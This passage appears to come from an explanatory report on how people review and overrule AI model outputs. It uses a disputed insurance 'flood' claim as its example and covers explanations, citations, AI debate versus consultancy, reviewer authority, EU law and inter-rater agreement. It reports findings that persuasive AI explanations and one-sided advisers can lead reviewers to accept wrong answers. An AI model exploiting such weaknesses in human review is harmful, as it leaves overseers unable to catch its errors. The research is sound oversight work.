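People were poor judges of whether a trace had helped them. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A trace that makes little sense to the reviewer may therefore be a useful warning.

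Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges with well-written explanations of energy forecasts. The explanations made the judges more confident but did not improve their accuracy on any of the five tasks. A control test suggested that the presence of extra text mattered more than its content. The study had no human participants, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

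### Sources and contradictions

Sources let reviewers check an answer themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether people also saw an explanation, three working links or both.

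| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 |

The gap is negative in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

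The best display depends on how accurate the model is. At these rates, sources alone would give higher accuracy if the model was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, sources with an explanation would do better.

Only 119 of the 308 people ever opened a link. People were right 60.1% of the time when they opened a link and 49.2% when they had links but ignored them. On questions the AI got wrong, those figures were 37.0% and 24.2%. People chose when to click, so some of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more often.

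Unopened links can also create false confidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one citation or five. Citations increased trust even when they were random, while checking them was associated with lower trust. The links in the study by Kim and colleagues were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and bad links would probably help much less.

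Contradictions are another useful cue. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in that study contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the Brazil question but gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, or roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, and in only three questions, so other features of those questions could explain some of the difference.

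Most people accepted the wrong answer even when a contradiction was visible. A display could therefore highlight conflicts within an output. For example, model A's output might contain both a claim that the word "flood" is unambiguous and a choice between two meanings of it.

### Arguments for and against

A team can ask for arguments on both sides of any case, even when the whole panel agrees. If all three models output "yes" on the flood claim, the team could ask one of them to make the best case for "no". This would at least show the handler a reading that the panel's answers left out. But if the panel's answer is correct, a good opposing argument could make the handler doubt it.

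Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested AI-written arguments for both possible answers to a question, using an AI that people knew was usually right. The 192 participants each answered four questions, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They could question a chatbot whose own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants read the arguments first.

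Those arguments made people move less towards the chatbot's answer, and they did better on the questions it got wrong. But the study found no significant benefit overall. People who read the arguments were 73% accurate and the others 69%, while the chatbot alone was 75% accurate. When a model is usually right, extra doubt can make people lose about as many correct answers as they gain.

In a second study, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's results, but the order of information may explain the difference. People in this study saw the AI's full answer first and may have looked for support for it, while DeepMind's most successful group saw quotations without a verdict to confirm.

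### Debate before human judges

In a debate, each side also has to answer the other's arguments. Two AI models, or two copies of one model, argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge decides which is right. The idea is that a false claim should be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which they assign a single AI an answer to argue for. That answer is right about half the time.

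*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy using claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views and half held sceptical ones. They judged whether each claim was true, questioned GPT-4o over three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then judged the claim again. The AI had reference sources and cited them. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

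Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied how 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Claims and judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
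| COVID-19, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate led to significantly higher final accuracy than consultancy, both overall and among people with mainstream views. The difference among sceptics could be due to chance.

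One-sided advice did the most damage when it contradicted someone who was already right. In the 140 sessions where this happened, people kept their correct answer only 49% of the time. Across all consultancy sessions, people ended up agreeing with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong.

But consultancy is easy to beat here because the adviser was right only half the time, and a real model is usually right more often. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would also be about 70%, as good as with debate, and a more accurate adviser would raise it further. The experiment therefore shows that debate protects people from an unreliable adviser, but not that it is better than advice from a good model.

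The result on science and technology claims is also weaker than it looks. Judges in the debate group started below 50% accuracy, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy too. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the nine-point difference in their final accuracy could be due to chance.

After a debate, judges were right more often when they were confident. Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of all post-debate judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. A team could send less confident decisions to a second reviewer.

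### Several judges after a debate

Combining separate judgments worked better than discussing them. When Carro and colleagues took the majority vote of small groups of people, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Discussion among people did not improve accuracy. Individuals in the discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after talking it over for three to ten minutes. These figures are not directly comparable with the voting figures, which are for groups. They still suggest that a team with two or three reviewers should record each person's decision before any discussion.

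Debate had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In another test, the researchers gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 conflicting beliefs about the topic and required them to agree after a debate. The group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. A debate format that helps a team's reviewers may therefore not help a model that replaces them.

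### When debate fails

Debate is least useful in several situations:

- **The judge has the same information as the debaters.** In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues note that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, it did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.
- **The debaters are no better than the judge at the question.** The same review cites a 2026 study that found a benefit only when the debaters could classify answers more accurately than the judge.
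- **The judge stops reading.** Google DeepMind's two opposing arguments were twice as long as any other display. People who saw them were about as accurate as people with no help, perhaps because they ignored them. The AI also had no training in arguing both sides.
- **Neither side is right.** A debate over whether the flood exclusion covers the whole loss could hide the possibility that it covers only part of it.
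- **One side argues more persuasively.** As the experiment with altered rhetoric found, style can influence the verdict even when the other side can reply.

A claims handler has the same policy and repair log as the models, so debate may add little if the handler has time to read both. Debate could be more useful when the relevant wording is hard to find in a 200-page policy. A procedure that has the models resolve their disagreements, such as Disagreement Resolution, could also eliminate the right answer before the handler sees it.

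### Why it matters whether the reviewer can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer, which would account for many of these results. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. A description of how it analysed the maze gives the reader little to check, but a line drawn from the entrance to the exit lets the reader confirm the answer in seconds.

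The paper lists 29 earlier tests of explanations. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. Twenty-one of these showed no such benefit, and in the other three, the AI's answer and confidence score had produced the benefit without an explanation.

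The pattern is striking, but the paper classified the explanations after the results were known. One of the five successes is also open to another interpretation. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when their conversations with the AI went beyond one exchange. They suggest that people may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the AI when they didn't. That strategy would help less as models come to know more than their reviewers.

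Some evidence can confirm an answer but not refute it. If the line through the maze crosses a wall, the AI's route is wrong, but another route may exist. Similarly, if model C misquotes the policy, the handler should reject the quotation, but "no" could still be the right answer.

Choosing between answers also requires evidence for each one. Fok imagines a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A line to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, but seeing the shortest route to each exit would. The handler likewise needs the policy wording that best supports each reading of "flood", not only the reading that most models chose.

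For the flood claim, these findings suggest showing the evidence before the models' answers and arguments. After the handler records a first judgment, the system could show the quotations from all three outputs, with duplicates merged and each quotation linked to its place in the policy or the repair log. It would then show the answers and arguments. Nobody has tested this arrangement with a panel of different models, but it resembles the display that worked best in Google DeepMind's study.

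A program can check that each quotation appears word for word in its source, as DeepMind's system did. The handler still has to check that the passage is relevant and that nothing nearby changes its meaning. A quotation from the exclusion, for example, could be accurate but leave out the notice that defines flood as a "general" condition.

As Fok notes, verification works only for questions with a demonstrably right answer. The handler can confirm that the notice is in the policy, but no quotation or link can settle whether "general" means the water must cover a wide area.

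## Keeping interpretation and the final decision with the person

Someone at the insurer has to decide whether "general" means that the water must cover a wide area. The claims handler can do so only if the insurer gives them final interpretive authority, meaning the final say on both the case and the criterion. Even if a job description grants this authority, working conditions may prevent the handler from using it.

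### What real authority requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be able to concentrate and act on a decision, and want to reduce the risks the oversight exists to prevent. These conditions lead to five practical requirements for the claims handler.

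| Requirement | What the handler needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power to override | The ability to reject every output and change the payment | A manager must approve each override, but nobody has to approve an acceptance |
| Time | Long enough to read the policy and think | The daily quota is too high for a full review |
| Source material | The whole policy and the repair log | The screen shows only the models' summaries |
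| Competence | Knowledge of policy wording, exclusions and the models' weaknesses | The handler can't explain a decision without repeating an output |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Overrides don't count against the handler | Bonuses depend on the number of claims closed |

Whether the handler has enough time is easy to check. A quota of 60 claims in an eight-hour day allows eight minutes per claim, but the sequence for the flood claim takes 20 minutes. After six minutes with the policy and the repair log, the handler would have two minutes left for everything else.

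The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends setting a maximum workload per shift and giving people no other tasks during reviews. It also recommends testing the decisions people make without the system's help and letting them halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. The handler might need to halt it if all three models had been using an expired policy.

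The Dutch data protection authority advises reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

Removing penalties may not be enough if reviewers put their employer's interests first. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an EU study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. These professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A claims handler whose employer saves $75,000 if the exclusion applies could face similar pressure.

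### How authority becomes nominal

The same EDPS report gives several examples of people who had formal authority but rarely used it or could not. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

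In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system compared tax and welfare records to identify overpayments. Employees were responsible for checking the resulting debt notices, but many sent them without a proper review because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

A high approval rate can be a warning sign, depending on how often the panel is wrong. In the earlier example with shared answers, the majority is wrong in 58 of the 288 split cases, so a handler who corrected every error would overrule it about 20% of the time. A handler who approved 99% of the majority's answers would overrule only about three, leaving at least 55 wrong answers in place, even though the insurer could report that a person had reviewed all 288 claims.

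A 20% override rate wouldn't prove that the reviews were careful, because the handler might be overruling the models in the wrong cases. For questions of interpretation, there may be no error rate to compare it with. One useful sign of careful review in those cases is a reading or reason in the handler's records that no model supplied.

### Why agreement can't settle what a rule means

The insurer's decision doesn't change the fact that the water came from a burst main. But how the insurer interprets "flood" helps determine how it handles every later claim involving a burst main, so someone has to be answerable for that interpretation.

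If all three models read "flood" the same way, their agreement might reflect how most people use the word, but it might also reflect shared training. The opinion article in Communications of the ACM warns of a cycle in which language models judge answers while newer models train on web text that earlier models wrote. The models could then agree on a definition that makes little sense to the people who use the system.

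Even a perfect survey of ordinary usage wouldn't settle the question, since usage was only one of the grounds for the decision in *Sosa*. An institution may also deliberately use a word in a narrower or broader sense than people do in conversation. The models can help the handler find relevant definitions and rules of interpretation, but these don't gain authority when more models cite them.

Even the handler's authority is final only within the insurer, and the handler can't choose a reading just because it costs the insurer least. The policy is a contract, and a court can reject the insurer's reading, as the New Jersey appeal judges did.

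### From a disputed word to an amended criterion

Once the handler has established that the dispute is about meaning, a reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. **State the rival readings.** The handler writes each one as a rule that a colleague could apply without seeing the outputs. The list should include plausible readings that no model proposed, such as the English view that flood is a matter of degree.
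2. **Choose one and give reasons.** The reasons should come from the policy's wording, its purpose and the rules for interpreting exclusions. "Two of the three models chose it" is not a reason.
3. **Amend the criterion.** The insurer can change its internal claims guidance immediately. It can't rewrite a policy that the owner has already bought, although it can use clearer wording in new ones.
4. **Apply the amended criterion to past and future cases.** The team adds it to the models' instructions and looks for earlier claims that it would have decided differently. Otherwise, two owners with the same policy and the same damage could get different answers.
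5. **Preserve the dissenting reading.** The record keeps the best argument for the rejected reading and names what would justify reopening the question, such as a new court ruling.

More precise definitions helped the eye specialists, but a new definition can also create errors. Before adopting one, the handler should test it on cases whose answers nobody disputes. For example, a definition of "flood" is wrong if it excludes a river overflowing across a town.

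### A decision record for the flood claim

Suppose the claim arises in New Jersey, the policy contains the notice from *Sosa*, and the repair log shows that the water reached only one house. The record could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the "flood" exclusion cover water from a burst main? |
| Facts | A main broke under the street. Water ran down one driveway and filled one basement. Source: repair log. |
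| First judgment | Probably not a flood (70% confident), recorded before reading the outputs. |
| Outputs | Over ten runs each, A gave "yes" ten times, B gave "yes" six times and C gave "no" ten times. |
| Reading 1 | A flood is a general condition that affects a wide area. |
| Reading 2 | A flood is a large amount of water covering land that is usually dry. |
| Decision | Reading 1. The exclusion does not apply. |
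| Reasons | The policy's own notice calls flood a "general" condition. If both readings are reasonable, the ambiguity favours the policyholder. |
| Reply to the best opposing argument | People do call any water on dry ground a flood, but the notice points to a narrower meaning. |
| Amended guidance | Under policies with this notice, water from a burst main that reaches only one property is not "flood". Refer the claim if the water spread further or the exclusion applies "regardless of its source". |
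| Past claims | Reconsider burst-main claims that the insurer refused under the same wording. |
| Dissent | Reading 2 remains on file. Reopen the question if a New Jersey court adopts it or the policy wording changes. |
| Responsibility | The handler's name, the date and the name of the person who approved the new guidance. |

The guidance is deliberately narrow. The handler doesn't need to decide for this claim whether a burst main that covers a whole district is a flood, so that question stays open in the record until a case raises it. The record also includes a warning to colleagues not to use the decision under the New York wording, which led to the opposite result.

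A later reader can challenge the facts and the interpretation in the record separately. If the water turns out to have reached six houses, the facts are wrong but the interpretation may still be sound. The facts remain useful even if a court rejects the interpretation.

### One expert or a committee

hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" over quality standards. That person can take advice but has the last word, which prevents conflicting labels and endless discussion. The post accepts that organisations working across several fields or cultures may need more people. It is a practitioner's opinion and offers no data.

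A single decision-maker makes it easier to treat similar cases alike. If one handler pays for a burst main on Monday and another refuses an identical claim on Tuesday, at least one owner has a legitimate complaint. But a consistent interpretation can still be wrong, and one person's blind spot can then affect every case.

Relying on one person also makes the results harder to interpret. In the study of Indian financial regulations, for example, nobody can tell whether the even split on interpretive items is due more to the two models or to the single adjudicator.

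Research on labelling and coding texts gives some reasons to keep disagreement visible. Texts that divided human coders also tended to divide models, so a split among people can mark an ambiguous text. A file containing only the final labels would hide that split, along with any dissenters whom a method such as Dawid–Skene had rated as incompetent. For material like the interview excerpts, a later researcher would learn more from a note explaining each interpretation than from an average score.

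These studies don't test whether a committee reaches better interpretations than an expert. Research also differs from claims handling because a researcher can publish two readings of an interview, but the insurer has to either pay the owner or refuse.

A committee needs a way to break ties that keeps the decision with people. In the five-label vote, the outcome depended on two models and an old label whenever the two people disagreed. The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently review high-impact decisions, with a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, referral to senior management.

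A sensible compromise is to have one named person own the criterion and to use a committee only when its meaning is in dispute. Suppose three handlers each spend 20 minutes on the first burst-main claim and then meet for half an hour. That takes 150 minutes of staff time, or 30 seconds per claim if their interpretation is then applied to 300 claims. Each handler should write down a view before the meeting. The owner of the criterion would make the final choice, and any dissent would be kept in the record.

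### What EU law requires

Two EU laws are relevant to whether a person actually has authority over the decision. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about individuals. An insurer would first have to check whether its panel is a high-risk system under the AI Act.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's text on human oversight. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

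- understand the system's capacities and limitations
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

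According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must in turn assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither this duty nor Article 14's list mentions time or protection from penalties, though "support" could be read to include both. Article 14 concerns the system's output, and its list doesn't mention authority to decide what the governing rule means. For example, an insurer could let claims handlers override any model but forbid them to question the insurer's definition of "flood".

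Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the causes of this bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide systems and the organisations that use them. For example, a provider can add a warning about overreliance, but the employer sets the quota that leaves no time to act on it. The calorie experiment also suggested that awareness alone may achieve little.

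These oversight duties have not yet begun to apply. After the 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two start dates:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I

Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after that. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

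The GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how far this right extends in its SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but refused to disclose how it had weighted her data, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

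The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if it played a "determining role" in whether a bank granted credit. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score and the bank generally wouldn't know how to. An automated decision of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The person must also be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

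The ruling doesn't set an approval rate above which human review stops counting. It also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so applying it to an insurer's own panel is an extrapolation. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), addresses that situation more directly. A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without really influencing the result. For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A handler who approved every majority answer might therefore not count as human involvement for a homeowner in the EU.

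Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still being negotiated when the AI Act's amendment took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies on government algorithms and argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He identified two flaws in the policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes. This creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to frontline staff.

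Suppose the insurer gives its handler eight minutes per claim and a panel that is often wrong. When an owner whose claim was wrongly refused complains, the insurer can point out that a trained person approved the refusal. The handler takes the blame for a failure that the quota and the panel made likely.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

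Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed. People have caught errors by automated systems in some settings, and better designs can help. In one design, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This improved accuracy on some tasks by preventing the person from choosing anything outside the set, so it doesn't suit a reviewer who must be free to reject every output.

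Sterz and colleagues also argue that people are morally responsible only if they have enough power over the outcome, enough knowledge, and control over their own actions. A handler who lacked the time to read the policy may not meet those conditions, in which case much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the quota. *Don't blame me* (2026) adds that organisations should communicate responsibilities clearly so that overseers don't become scapegoats. The EDPS checklist recommends looking for the root cause after a failure, and says a system that needs frequent human correction shouldn't be used until its developers have fixed it.

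These replies show that oversight can work under good conditions, but not that any particular scheme does. Green's demand for evidence in advance therefore still applies. A private insurer has no equivalent of democratic review, but it can test whether its handlers catch the panel's errors before relying on them to do so.

The first flaw Green identifies concerns people's ability to catch mistakes, so it matters less for questions of interpretation. Part of the case for letting a person decide what "flood" means is that the person can explain the choice, hear objections and answer for the result. A handler who was no more accurate than the models on factual questions could still be the right person to make that choice. The second flaw remains, because an insurer could use a handler's signature to legitimize a reading that effectively came from the models.

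## How to measure whether adjudication is reliable

A claims handler's decisions are consistent if another handler, or the same handler a month later, would decide the same claims the same way. They are correct if they match the true answers, where those exist. Handlers who always agree may all make the same mistake, so a team has to measure consistency and correctness separately.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

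Two reviewers who accept most cases will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two handlers review the same 100 outputs:

| | Handler 2 accepts | Handler 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
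| Handler 1 accepts | 70 | 10 |
| Handler 1 rejects | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two handlers review the same 100 outputs, each accepts 80, and they agree on 80% of the outputs. If their decisions were unrelated, both would accept 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The low kappa reflects a real weakness, since the handlers agree on only 10 of the 30 outputs that at least one of them rejects.

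If each handler had accepted half the outputs, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Comparing kappas from queues with different mixes of cases can therefore mislead. With a sample of only 100, the true kappa here could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.60.

Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers who have judged the same cases. A team needs Krippendorff's alpha when it has more than two reviewers, when reviewers skipped some cases, or when it wants one measure that also works for numerical scales. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used alpha for groups of 15 and 20 people who labelled quotations from community conversations, and reported low to medium agreement, which it describes as unsurprising for such a subjective task.

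### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement can come from the question as well as the reviewers. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled 100 responses that AI models gave when users challenged them. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on whether a response contained an apology, but only 0.54 on whether the model had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. Merging those four categories into two raised it to 0.67. The same people read the same responses, so much of the difference must come from the categories.

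*Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, a review of medical research, reports a similar contrast. In one trial, central reviewers and local investigators agreed on the cause of death 88% of the time (kappa 0.79). In another, they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused a patient's medical problem (kappa 0.31). The second kappa is weighted, which means it gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. According to *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results*, answers one step apart earned 0.75 of full credit, and answers two steps apart earned 0.5.

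The method of comparing answers can also lower the score. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, the study of Indian financial regulations, a program matched a second person's answers to the reference on 36 of 44 numerical questions. The other eight answers were equivalent to the reference but in a different format.

The same study tested whether other people would decide disputed items the same way its author did. Two of the author's acquaintances judged 62 of those items without seeing the author's decisions, the judge models' verdicts or each other's answers. They agreed with each other on 82.3% of the items (kappa 0.65). Agreement between pairs of the three people ranged from 76% to 100% on numerical and interpretive items but was only 62.5% on temporal ones. Each of the three sided with Gemini on 52% or 53% of the 62 items, so the author was not alone in splitting them almost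 evenly between the two judge models.

In a typical temporal item, the task is to work out when rules published on 1 September 2014 came into force if they took effect ninety days later. Reviewers can check the answer, so a date calculator may help them more than discussing meaning would. Most of the interpretive items involved finding a rule or threshold in a short passage, which is easier than deciding what "flood" means.

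If two handlers disagree about which claims count as "flood", the insurer can give both the same written interpretation and a fresh set of claims. If their kappa rises, the criterion was the main problem. If it stays low, they may be applying the interpretation differently or finding different facts.

### Reviewers who agree and are wrong

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) gives an example of agreement without accuracy. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience looked at pages from 50 past A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which does better. They predicted the winner correctly 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, and even their confident predictions were right only 49.3% of the time. Yet they agreed with one another fairly well, with an average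 kappa of 0.53.

Dooskin attributes this to the practitioners sharing the same folk wisdom about web design. Their votes were so similar that 15 of them counted as about 1.8 independent votes. The study comes from a company that sells AI predictions of these tests. Screenshots may also contain too little information for anyone to predict the winner, whereas a claims handler with the policy and the repair log has much more.

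The company's AI judge had a similar problem. It gave unanimous verdicts on 33 tests and was right on 75.8% of them, but version B had won 31 of those tests, so always choosing B would have scored 93.9%. The kappa between its verdicts and the real results was −0.10. An earlier run had also given unanimous verdicts on 31 of the tests, and the two runs gave the same verdict on all 31.

Extra reviewers, like extra models, add little if they make the same mistakes. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) simulated assessors who were wrong 20% of the time. Using three assessors instead of one raised a trial's chance of detecting a real effect from 40.1% to 55.9% when their judgments were weakly correlated, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when the correlation was very strong.

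### How reference labels become contaminated

Reference labels can favour a model if the people who made them saw its outputs. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested this with 410 crowdworkers. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The study scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided, and the same outputs scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

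The suggestions also made people look more consistent. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% when they worked unaided to 38% when the screen had already highlighted the labels. Use of one label, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 times to 19. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. The experiment shows that the model changed the standard used to judge it, but doesn't show which labels were better.

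Re-examining only disagreements causes another problem. Suppose a model and an old set of labels are each right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent. They agree on 820 cases, so the model's measured accuracy is 82%. A team then re-examines the other 180. If it decides every case correctly, it sides with the model on 90 of them, and the model's measured accuracy rises to 91%. If it tosses a coin for each case, it also sides with the model on about 90, and the measured accuracy again rises to about 91%. The rise is therefore no evidence that the new labels are better. In addition, the ten cases that the model and the old labels both got wrong are never re-examined, so they still count as correct.

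*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of multilingual text labelling, protects against the first problem by revealing the models' outputs only after people have recorded their own labels. An expert then re-examined a subset chosen for its disagreements, so the second problem could remain.

Checking only one kind of answer can also introduce bias. Suppose the handlers wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims and wrongly pay 10% of invalid ones, while a senior reviewer makes each mistake 5% of the time, independently of the handlers. If the reviewer checks only the refusals, formulas from Kahan and colleagues show that wrong refusals fall to 0.5% but wrong payments rise to 14.5%. Wrong payments rise because the reviewer corrects none of the handlers' wrong payments and overturns some correct refusals.

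### The hallucination study

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, published in May 2026, had both sources of contamination. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked summaries of news articles for hallucinations, meaning claims that the article did not support. When the models' answers and the dataset's original label did not all match, two of the study's authors re-judged the summary. They saw the original label, each model's reason and the exact words it had marked as unsupported. They first worked separately, using their own definitions of hallucination, and then discussed the cases on which they differed.

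The two adjudicators initially agreed on 87.8% of the 41 disputed cases in one dataset and 83% of the 100 in another. But most of these cases ended up labeled as hallucinations, so chance agreement was high. If each adjudicator used that label as often as it appears in the final decisions, kappa was only about 0.57 in both datasets.

The five-label vote decided any case that discussion didn't settle, so the models' label prevailed whenever both models had disagreed with the original label. There can't have been many such cases, since the adjudicators had initially disagreed on only 5 cases in the smaller dataset and 17 in the larger.

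The smaller dataset has 235 summaries. In the table, the last column is a calculation from the study's counts.

| | Original labels | After adjudication | If a coin had decided the 41 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini's accuracy | 86.0% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy | 87.7% | 96.2% | 91.3% |
| Both models match the label | 82.6% | 88.9% | 87.0% |

GPT-5 Mini gained less than it would have if coin tosses had decided the final labels. Gemini gained more, because the final label matched its verdict in 32 of the 41 cases, which is unlikely to be luck. But the adjudicators had read Gemini's reasons, so the study can't show whether they agreed with Gemini because it was right or because it was persuasive.

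The figures for the larger dataset are even weaker, because the adjudicators judged only the first 100 of 242 disputed cases and the study assumed that the rest would follow the same pattern. In both datasets, nobody re-examined the cases where the models agreed with the original label, which were more than 80% of the total.

The results suggest that people who see the models' evidence will often prefer it to an old label, so such labels are worth rechecking. They don't show how accurate the models are. To measure accuracy, people would need to label a random sample of all the summaries without seeing any outputs.

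### Adjudication as a reference standard in medicine

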